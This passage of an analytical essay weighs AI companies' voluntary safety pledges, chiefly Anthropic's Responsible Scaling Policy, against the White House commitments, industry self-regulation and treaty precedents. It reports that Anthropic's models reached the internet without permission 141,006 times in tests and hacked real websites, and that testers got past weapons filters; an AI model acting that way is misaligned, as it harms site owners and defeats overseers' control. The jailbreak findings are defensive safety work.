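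Habryka also argued that almost half of all safety researchers worked at Anthropic, where the RSP guided most safety work. Karnofsky answered that the policy had organised much of that work, but that the work would have made sense without it. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the ratios, and attributed perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the work at Anthropic to the RSP's priorities. Even if 60 per cent were right for everyone outside Anthropic, these figures would imply about 40 per cent of the total effort, which is a lot but not most of it.

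How much harm that effort did depends on what direct campaigning would have achieved. Karnofsky has seen almost no political support for slowing AI immediately, and more for rules based on testing. He thinks the past few years are even stronger evidence against campaigns for an immediate pause than against if-then policies. Habryka replies that he had other measures in mind, such as legal liability for harm and moratoriums on data centres, and that support for new laws takes years to build. His best example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have introduced liability. The legislature passed it, so there was some support for direct measures, but the governor vetoed it. If-then policies probably did draw effort away from such campaigns, but it is much less clear that this prevented any law from being enacted.

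### When admitting danger means stopping

A pause commitment can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Suppose staff test a new model and the results are ambiguous. If they conclude that it has crossed the threshold, the company must halt its most valuable work. This can influence their conclusion even if nobody lies. Staff can ask for one more test, or demand stronger evidence that the model has crossed the threshold than that it hasn't.

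Karnofsky says he felt this pressure as Anthropic prepared for its highest safety tiers. Everyone knew that if Anthropic declared a model over one of the upper thresholds, the RSP would require the company to pause or slow down alone. He expected this to damage Anthropic badly and do the public little good. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls, and he later explained that the pressure was psychological and did not come from executives. His account helps justify the rewrite he led, but it is also an awkward admission for someone at Anthropic. Williams and Freund note the same incentive and warn that it could mislead outsiders about the risk.

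The more a company stands to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, the stronger its incentive not to admit it. It was easier for Anthropic to be cautious when it activated its ASL-3 protections on ambiguous evidence, because they were ready and it didn't have to stop work. OpenAI had more to lose over Astra. Its prompt announcement suggests that companies can resist the pressure, but it also read its duty to halt narrowly, which made the admission much less disruptive. So even when the pressure doesn't change a test result, it may change how a company interprets the rule.

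An unachievable requirement can also distort safety work. Karnofsky says Anthropic had two poor options for preparing for the higher tiers. Staff could pursue long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. He also worries that people who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose. Much of the compliance work falls on the employees who care most about safety, which can take them away from more useful projects.

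One of Karnofsky's critics drew the opposite lesson from the pressure on risk assessments. The critic argued that if a company cannot assess danger honestly when a pause is at stake, people should doubt its ability to govern itself, and that removing the commitment to pause leaves it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky answered that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this doesn't prove a failure of governance. That is fair, but it doesn't address the concern about unsafe releases. A company may well write more honest risk reports when they can't trigger a pause, but an honest report reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

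### Would outside assessors solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to let somebody else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 of the RSP takes only a small step towards this, requiring independent review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund put it, the company grades its own homework. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do this work more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create some by committing to use them.

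Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed, even if they at first misunderstand what its safeguards are for. In an exchange about Anthropic's filters, Habryka doubted that they were much of an obstacle, citing a public demonstration in which testers got past them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic pointed out that the testers had asked about a chemical weapon, which the filters did not then cover. One of the testers agreed and said the team had missed a footnote. But the team had later found a way past the biological filters as well, after about 40 hours of work, and reported it to Anthropic, which fixed the flaw.

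But finding a hole in a filter is easier than judging whether a model is too dangerous to develop. An outside assessor would face the same ambiguous evidence as the company, and Karnofsky expects the ambiguity to last a long time. A rule could require a halt whenever the company failed to prove that the risk was low, but that might mean halting very often. The assessor may also depend on the company for access and future contracts. Independent assessment would still be an improvement, because it would take the decision away from people with a product to release. But a halt would be just as expensive, so the company would still have a strong reason to influence the result.

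### A pledge without sanctions in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry is a much larger test of what a pledge does while it stands. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. The trade magazine Chemical Processing acknowledges that some people saw it as an attempt to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

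Under the programme, firms had to organise certain things, but they did not have to cut pollution by any set amount. Using less paper in its offices was enough for a company to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

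King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. In 1990 the members were dirtier than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly over the following years.

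That second result is less secure than it sounds, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That method can estimate the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' progress, but more confident that it didn't speed it up. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the pace rose after 1990, but the faster progress came from non-members, possibly because the programme drew outside attention to firms that hadn't joined.

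King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A heavy polluter had good reason to join, because membership made it look like everyone else and gave it a defence if something went wrong. Once inside, it could adopt the programme on paper and do little more. They call this a "smoke screen" because, without the programme, firms would have responded to public pressure in different ways and outsiders could have seen which were serious. They contrast it with the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which reportedly reduced the risk of accidents. That industry had fewer firms and less competition, and a federal regulator backed the institute, once ordering a shutdown after the institute raised concerns.

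For AI, the study is better evidence about vague pledges than about precise ones. A promise to halt at a stated threshold requires much more than a promise to keep improving. But even a precise pledge has the weakness King and Lenox describe if companies write their own thresholds and judge their own results. Outsiders would also find it harder to expose companies that fall short, because AI developers file nothing like the emissions records that made this study possible.

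Responsible Care later became stricter, with mandatory compliance and audits. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He adds that successful programmes usually rely on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have third parties check compliance.

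### Can talk pull action after it?

A weak pledge that grows into a stricter one is roughly what Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen would hope for. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), they argue that announcing an ideal can stimulate a company to improve even if it never fully lives up to it. They therefore think a gap between what a company says about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what it does can be useful, though most writers treat it as a fault to eliminate. On their view, critics who insist that companies describe only what they already do could remove a source of change.

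Their argument is theoretical, and they have since qualified it. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) they borrow a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A person who says "I promise" has made a promise at once, but what happens next depends on how other people respond. A company also can't ensure that its announcement leads to action, because employees, critics and customers will respond in their own ways. The three scholars also concede that treating talk as a form of action can obscure how hard it is to turn talk into action.

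Later work suggests when this is likely to go wrong. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that managers who keep repeating an ideal without practising it first attract their employees' attention and then lose their engagement. To avoid this, managers have to stop trying to persuade themselves and let others argue with them. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* examines an award-winning cosmetics company whose high ambitions raised its employees' moral expectations, which made it more open to charges of hypocrisy when its practice fell short. In *License to Critique* (2017), Christensen and his co-authors argue that a sustainability standard has to be partly fixed and partly open, so that it stays relevant and can adapt. Karnofsky's complaint that people treated the RSP as a "sacred cow" is about a policy that had become too fixed.

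### Telling aspiration from washing

A company's conduct while its pledge is in force is a better test than its sincerity, because outsiders can rarely establish what executives believe, and Karnofsky's case shows that well-meaning people can promote a target they doubt anyone can reach. An aspiring company moves staff and money towards the target before the deadline, says how far it still has to go, and lets informed outsiders check. Lobbying is also evidence. A company that supports a law requiring what it has promised is giving up its freedom to retreat, while one that cites its promise as a reason not to legislate is using the promise as a substitute for a law.

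By these tests, the old RSP contained both aspiration and washing. The work on jailbreaks was aspiration, because Anthropic assigned people to it, published a report on the results and fixed flaws that outsiders found. The promise of security against states was closer to washing, because Karnofsky thought it was out of reach without a pause, yet Habryka says employees were still assuring him that the company was on track.

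The roadmap that replaced those targets sets what Anthropic calls "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". Publishing the grades would meet the test of disclosure, but Anthropic grades itself. The grades will be more convincing if some are bad and if outsiders with access to the company agree with the good ones.

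## What is a modest promise worth when it is kept?

The main attraction of a modest promise is that the company will probably keep it. AI companies have made enough modest promises to check whether they do. Sixteen companies signed the eight White House pledges: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. Much of what they promised was already good practice at a large developer, and no pledge required a company to stop work on a model.

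### What the sixteen companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

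The average company scored 52 per cent, Wang and colleagues found. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. On protecting model weights the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (One table in the longer version shows 23 per cent, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text lists Palantir among the eleven.)

Companies may have kept more than half their pledges, because a zero in these figures means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the sixth pledge, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about how, since a detailed description could help a thief. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents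 anyone from detecting some of the abuse there.

### Did companies keep the easier pledges more often?

| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
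| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The two pledges closest to ordinary business, protecting model weights and building AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, were among the lowest scoring, which suggests that ease was not all that mattered. Secrecy may explain the low scores on protecting weights. The pledge on society's challenges also asked companies to help citizens understand the technology, and no company got that point. Anthropic scored zero on that pledge and full marks on five of the other seven, which probably reflects what it had published more than what it was doing.

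The top score is inflated, because many companies got full credit for marking audio and images even though they made neither. But the eight that did make them averaged about 84 per cent, higher than the average for any other pledge. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets standards for labelling the origin of media. The other two, Apple and Stability AI, were the only companies to lose points. So companies did best where many were already working on a common standard.

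The effect of ease is clearer within each pledge, where most companies did the easy part and showed no evidence of doing the rest. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum to share safety information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which they shared non-public information with the government. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only those two had tested for every kind of risk the pledge listed.

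It's also unclear how much the pledges changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, had an average compliance score of 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten companies. Companies that signed first scored higher than those that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the earlier signers' existing business better. High compliance can mean that a promise required little change, so the scores would be more informative if companies had reported what they did differently because of the pledges. The researchers recommend that future commitments require this.

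### Anthropic's smaller promise

Anthropic's February 2026 RSP is a better test because it sets deadlines and requires reporting. Besides keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with its own assessment of how dangerous its models are, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures. The non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap adds dated goals.

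Williams and Freund describe the promises that Anthropic makes regardless of what its rivals do as "relatively modest". Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing in a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even if Anthropic keeps them all, it has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about which models to release.

Anthropic has kept to the schedule for Risk Reports. It published the first with the new policy in February and the second on 14 August, so the third isn't due until mid-February 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to the Roadmap.

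| Goal | Target date | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Prepare a small trial of a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
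| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built a working prototype |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Did part of the work, then retired the goal on 19 October |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The last result is the best. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident that it could build a system to match all the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in its weapons filters. It tested the system on eight questions about biological weapons, each against three generations of filters. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human attempt, and it took a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic met this difficult goal without the threat of a pause.

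Other goals were much less demanding. A company can hardly fail to begin a project or write an internal report. After finishing the report on customers' data, Anthropic decided not to set a further goal, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true, but without a further goal, outsiders have no date by which to expect a result.

The postponed security trial shows the advantage of a goal a company can revise. In May, Anthropic delayed the trial by four and a half months so staff could work on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon. A rigid deadline might have led staff to finish a less useful project first, as Karnofsky feared had happened under the old policy.

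The goal concerning Claude's constitution went worst. Anthropic published the constitution and tested its models against it, but it looked for holes in its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. It then retired the goal without replacing it, so the current Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) has no dated goal for alignment, though the company still plans to keep the public constitution up to date. In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

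Anthropic doesn't describe any goal as missed in these entries. But it gives reasons and dates for each change, even the correction of a mistyped deadline, so readers can reach a less favorable conclusion than the company did.

### How good were the Risk Reports?

METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR then updated its review to account for revisions Anthropic planned, but *Review of "Risks from automated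 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the support inadequate.

The policy did not require Anthropic to let METR review the section, so the company did more than it had promised. Readers also learned from the review that the conclusion was probably right but the argument for it was weak, which they could not have learned from the report alone.

The August report contained a more serious admission. The filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

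Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the others, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused real danger. But it says the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and it has raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low.

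A modest promise may not be easy to keep. In February, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections, apparently without knowing that they did not cover its contractors. On a strict reading, it was already breaking the easiest promise in the policy when it made it. Williams and Freund had been reassured that the rewrite lowered none of these protections, but no one outside the company, including them, could have known about the gap.

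Anthropic has already loosened part of the new policy. One threshold originally covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make new, catastrophic biological or chemical weapons. In May, Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, a change it says was made "to better track the threat model of concern". Three months later, it reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to extend its protections to more uses of its models. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic adopted it when the old threshold may have been about to apply, much as it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard a year earlier.

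In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he was wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports. He is grateful for alarming information that he thinks Anthropic did not have to disclose. He is less impressed by some of the reasoning, such as Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably catch a model that was misbehaving widely. He replies that its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during tests, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a review prompted by OpenAI's troubles revealed this. He also expects any leading company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he wants companies to honour their thresholds even then.

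Outside review of the whole report would help. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request it since April but did not do so for the August report. The policy's narrow condition for compulsory review may soon apply. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part is the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic heavily redacts the next Risk Report, that report will be the first that outsiders must review.

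### What small promises can build

A company that reports on a schedule has to revisit its earlier claims. Under the RSP, each Risk Report must cover noteworthy changes to safeguards and any Roadmap goals that Anthropic missed. That duty gave Anthropic a reason to correct its February rating in public, when it could have fixed the filters and said nothing. Over several years, such reports would also show whether later evidence tends to support a company's reassurances, which a single impressive promise cannot show.

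Modest promises also give legislators a working example, which helps because legislators find it easiest to require what companies already do. Williams and Freund point out that the contents of Risk Reports resemble what companies must report to the authorities under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

That resemblance also weakens the case for the promise. If the law already requires Anthropic to assess these risks and report them to officials, promising to do so mainly adds a public version of the report. That version has been valuable, since few people outside the company would otherwise have learned about the contractors, but the promise adds less than it would have in 2023.

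It is also unclear whether the reports change any decisions. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. But it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rise from one low rating to another may not justify a slowdown, and the policy does not specify what rating would.

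A modest promise can also lose value while the company keeps it. Filters that were adequate for 2025's models may be inadequate for 2027's, because attackers improve and the models can give them more help. Anthropic admits that it cannot guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. If other developers and regulators come to treat its current protections as the standard, a company could meet that standard every year while the danger grew.

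Wang and colleagues raise a related worry about the White House pledges, that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. People usually make this complaint about ambitious promises, but it also applies to modest ones if the public hears that sixteen companies have pledged to make AI safe and never learns how little some of the pledges required.

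### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of an environmental treaty that started small. It began with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, which its members soon replaced with a complete phase-out. In 1992, as scientific evidence of ozone loss grew, they brought the phase-out date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Members could vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covered, without waiting for every state to ratify a new treaty. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer members comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

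The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed but never ratified it. Canada promised a 6 per cent cut, but its emissions rose. In December 2011 the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw, saying compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The treaty allowed members to leave with a year's notice, so Canada left about two weeks before the target period ended. Like Anthropic with its pause commitment, Canada withdrew its promise before anyone could formally find it in breach.

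On this evidence, the modest start looks much better, but the demanding Kyoto agreement achieved more than Canada's exit suggests. The countries that stayed in met their targets, although several bought credits from abroad and others benefited from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. The European Union set up its carbon market in 2005 partly to meet its Kyoto target, and the market still limits emissions now that the treaty's first round of targets has ended.

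Greenhouse gas emissions were also much harder to cut than CFCs. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be cheap for many uses once manufacturers had a reason to look for them. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories everywhere, and in 1997 most of these sources had no cheap replacement. Montreal's opening cut of 50 per cent could therefore be a more modest promise than Kyoto's 5 per cent. If Kyoto had started with smaller cuts, governments might still not have wanted to tighten them.

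AI safety includes problems of both kinds. Filters that block requests for help with weapons resemble CFC substitutes, because the filters proved affordable and other companies introduced them too. A modest promise about filters could plausibly grow stricter. Protecting model weights from theft by states, or pausing while rivals continue, is more like cutting carbon emissions in the 1990s, and a small first step may not make the next one easier.

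Montreal's members also had to agree on changes together, so no country could relax its own limits while it remained in the treaty. Anthropic can revise the RSP on its own, and it issued four new versions between April and July 2026. One version gave the Trust the power to demand outside review, and the next narrowed the weapons threshold.

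## Can a commitment be both demanding and likely to be kept?

A company that wants to promise a lot can make the promise conditional, either by stating in advance when it may do less or by offering to act only if its rivals do. It can also make the promise difficult to change. AI companies have tried versions of all these designs, but have rarely attached a penalty to using the exceptions.

### Escape clauses that cost something to use

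Almost every trade agreement has an escape clause, which lets a government suspend its obligations for a time without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments that want open trade would accept this. In their model, two countries bargain over the rules and then set their trade barriers period after period, but neither government can foresee how hard its own industries will press for protection. The pressure may at times be so strong that a government will raise tariffs whatever it has signed. If there is no escape clause, it has to break the agreement, and the other country may retaliate for years. The clause lets it raise tariffs for a period, accept a penalty agreed beforehand, and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The other country tolerates this because it may need the clause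 itself one day.

The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough that governments don't use the clause constantly, which would leave the agreement achieving little, but low enough that a government under severe pressure doesn't abandon the agreement altogether. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement of the post-war decades, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporters or face equivalent retaliation. Countries could avoid this penalty by accusing the exporter of dumping, meaning selling at unfairly low prices, and raising tariffs without compensating anyone. Rosendorff and Milner expect governments to use an exit more often when its penalty is lower. They conclude that countries cooperate more deeply and for longer with an escape clause that carries a moderate penalty than with no escape clause.

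AI companies' clauses look more like the dumping complaint, because each depends on someone else's bad behaviour. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) offered developers a model clause a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect. Anthropic had already written its own clause, which it later widened, and OpenAI added one in 2025.

| Clause | When the company may use it | What the company must do |
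|---|---|---|
| METR, suggested wording, 2023 | It finds the risk from other developers unacceptable and has exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive lobbying | Tell staff, the board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state, in which AI would help with defence | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly |
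| Anthropic, wording in force in May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep stronger safeguards than the rival |

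Using METR's clause would hurt a company most, because the company would have to tell officials that its own systems posed an immediate catastrophic danger. An official who received such a statement would find it hard to do nothing. METR thought companies would work harder on safeguards to avoid making this admission. The clause doesn't require the company to tell the public, but the whole staff would know, so the news would probably leak.

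Anthropic's wider clause required a much weaker admission. The company could say that AI in general was dangerous while arguing that its own model added little to the danger, and the clause was based on that argument. Anthropic already warns about AI regularly, so another warning would do it little harm. Lobbying costs money, but a company that favours regulation would do some anyway. The wider clause also no longer required Anthropic to consult governments before loosening its rules.

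OpenAI can use its clause only if it concludes that overall risk has not risen much. That conclusion would reassure people, while METR's statement would alarm them. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in other respects. It applies only after a rival has released its system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's, although this requires little if the rival has almost none.

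Critics have objected to such clauses from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an early critique of Anthropic's policy and others like it, listed "a white knight clause that kills commitments" among their three biggest failures. That criticism is too sweeping for METR's version. But none of the four clauses sets a fixed penalty for invoking it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked its own, so nobody knows what the consequences would be. If Karnofsky is right that nobody would have been alarmed had Anthropic invoked its clause, even a company that frankly admitted to using one might face few consequences.

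A company could set a real penalty for using the clause by promising to wait eight weeks first, or to pay a large sum to an independent safety fund. It could also make the exemption expire, as in the trade model, where a country returns to its obligations in the next period. But a government negotiates the penalty with a trading partner who wants it to be severe, while an AI company writes both the promise and the penalty. The model also depends on bad years being temporary. If competition in AI is intense every year, a company would have to accept the penalty repeatedly, and would probably drop the commitment instead.

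The RSP that Anthropic had in force in 2025 was also flexible in a different way, because it fixed the standard but left the method open. If Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, its executives could approve simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. They might block some answers, substitute a less capable model for certain subjects, or keep the weights on an isolated network. If these weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. This makes a demanding promise easier to keep without lowering the standard. However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the substitute was good enough, and they only had to share their plan with the board and the Trust.

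### "We will if others do"

Unlike an escape clause, which releases a company when its rivals behave badly, a conditional promise binds the company only when they behave well. Such a promise should be easier to keep, because the company never has to bear the burden alone. It also fits what many people in the industry now say they want. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They urged Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

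Individual companies have slowed down despite competition. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. But these pauses lasted weeks, and a company might not accept a year-long pause unless others joined it.

Anthropic's current policy includes conditional promises, such as one to delay its most capable models if every competitor with a similar model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether this condition holds. That is plausible, since Anthropic took about eleven months to notice that its own weapons filters were off for contractors, and no rival could have detected this from outside. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of their security secret.

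The condition is harder still to meet because it applies to every competitor, so one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. Suppose, for illustration, that each competitor has an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to show that its safeguards are adequate. The chance that all of them can do so is about 51 per cent with three competitors and about 33 per cent with five.

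If each company will act only on strong evidence that the others are acting, none may start, even if all are willing. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough states have ratified them. AI companies could similarly give their evidence to a body they all trust, which would announce when enough of them had met the standard.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, considers how developers could all pause if one of them found that a model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Everyone would then have a reason to stop, whereas the escape clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI could allow them to lower their safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous model. But the developer that made the discovery would have to report it promptly, and each of the others could gain by secretly carrying on. An agreement between competitors to hold back their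 products might also break competition law.

Axios compares this race to a prisoner's dilemma, where the central difficulty is secret cheating. Each player does better by racing whether or not the others slow down, so a company that has promised to slow down if its rivals do has a reason to break that promise as soon as they slow down. Checking on one another helps only if a company caught cheating faces consequences.

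### A race with voluntary promises and penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what such penalties could achieve. Two developers race to build a valuable AI system, each working either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs extra money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. An unsafe winner has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy does better.

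Two unsafe developers win the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk of disaster. If the prize is much larger than everything else at stake, safe work is better for the pair when *s*(1 − *r*) is less than 1. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, this means a disaster risk above one-third. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so competition favours unsafe work until *r* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78 per cent. Between one-third and 78 per cent, both developers would be better off working safely, but competition pushes them towards unsafe work.

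Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other, before the race, to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses can work unsafely without penalty, but if one promises and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. At low risk, developers that refuse to promise and work unsafely come to dominate, which is the best result in the model. In the lower part of the range of risk where competition causes problems, the most successful developers promise, keep their promise and punish those that cheat. At higher risks, developers tend to work safely even without a promise.

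Punishing all unsafe work, whatever a developer had promised, did worse in two cases. When punishment slowed the unsafe developer a lot and the punisher only a little, it discouraged risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. When it slowed both equally, much more unsafe work remained in the troublesome range.

These results depend on severe penalties. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a developer that works safely. Even then, some developers promise and cheat if punishing them greatly harms the punisher. When an institution imposes a penalty half as large, the benefits in the troublesome range shrink. A fine under SB 53 would not noticeably slow a large AI company. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one possible sanction, but firms that missed their climate targets suffered little damage of that kind.

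The model also leaves out harm to people who aren't in the race. The only loss from a disaster is the unsafe developer's winnings. If the model counted that harm, unsafe work would be beneficial under a much smaller range of conditions, and letting developers refuse to promise would look less attractive. The model also treats safety as all or nothing, so it can't compare a demanding promise with a modest one. It does give a reason to think companies could make voluntary promises and largely keep them, if others could detect cheating and penalize it heavily.

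### Separating a company's plans from its advice

Since February 2026, Anthropic has set out its own plans alongside its recommendations for all developers, and the two can differ greatly. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends controls that would restrict even a chief executive's ability to get round the company's rules on using the model. For its own part, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

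Under this design, the company publishes a demanding standard but promises only what it expects to achieve. This should also prevent the kind of confusion that arose over the old RSP. Williams and Freund think the separation makes sense, but they point out that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its own, more modest commitments.

One objection is that advice persuades few people if the adviser doesn't follow it. If a company says a safeguard is essential but works without it, a legislator may conclude that it isn't essential. There would also be no company using the safeguard to show that it was practical. Admitting that it doesn't follow its own advice may protect Anthropic from a charge of hypocrisy, as it protected the "honest hypocrites" in the experiments, but it doesn't make the advice more convincing.

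Still, a firm can sincerely support a carbon tax without volunteering to pay one alone, since the tax does most of its good when everyone pays. Anthropic is in a similar position if it is right that the danger depends on the whole industry. It says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. So how hard the company campaigns for such a system is a fair test of whether it means its advice. Williams and Freund think it is doing less than its own argument implies it should, though they recognise that the politics are difficult.

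### Rules for changing a promise

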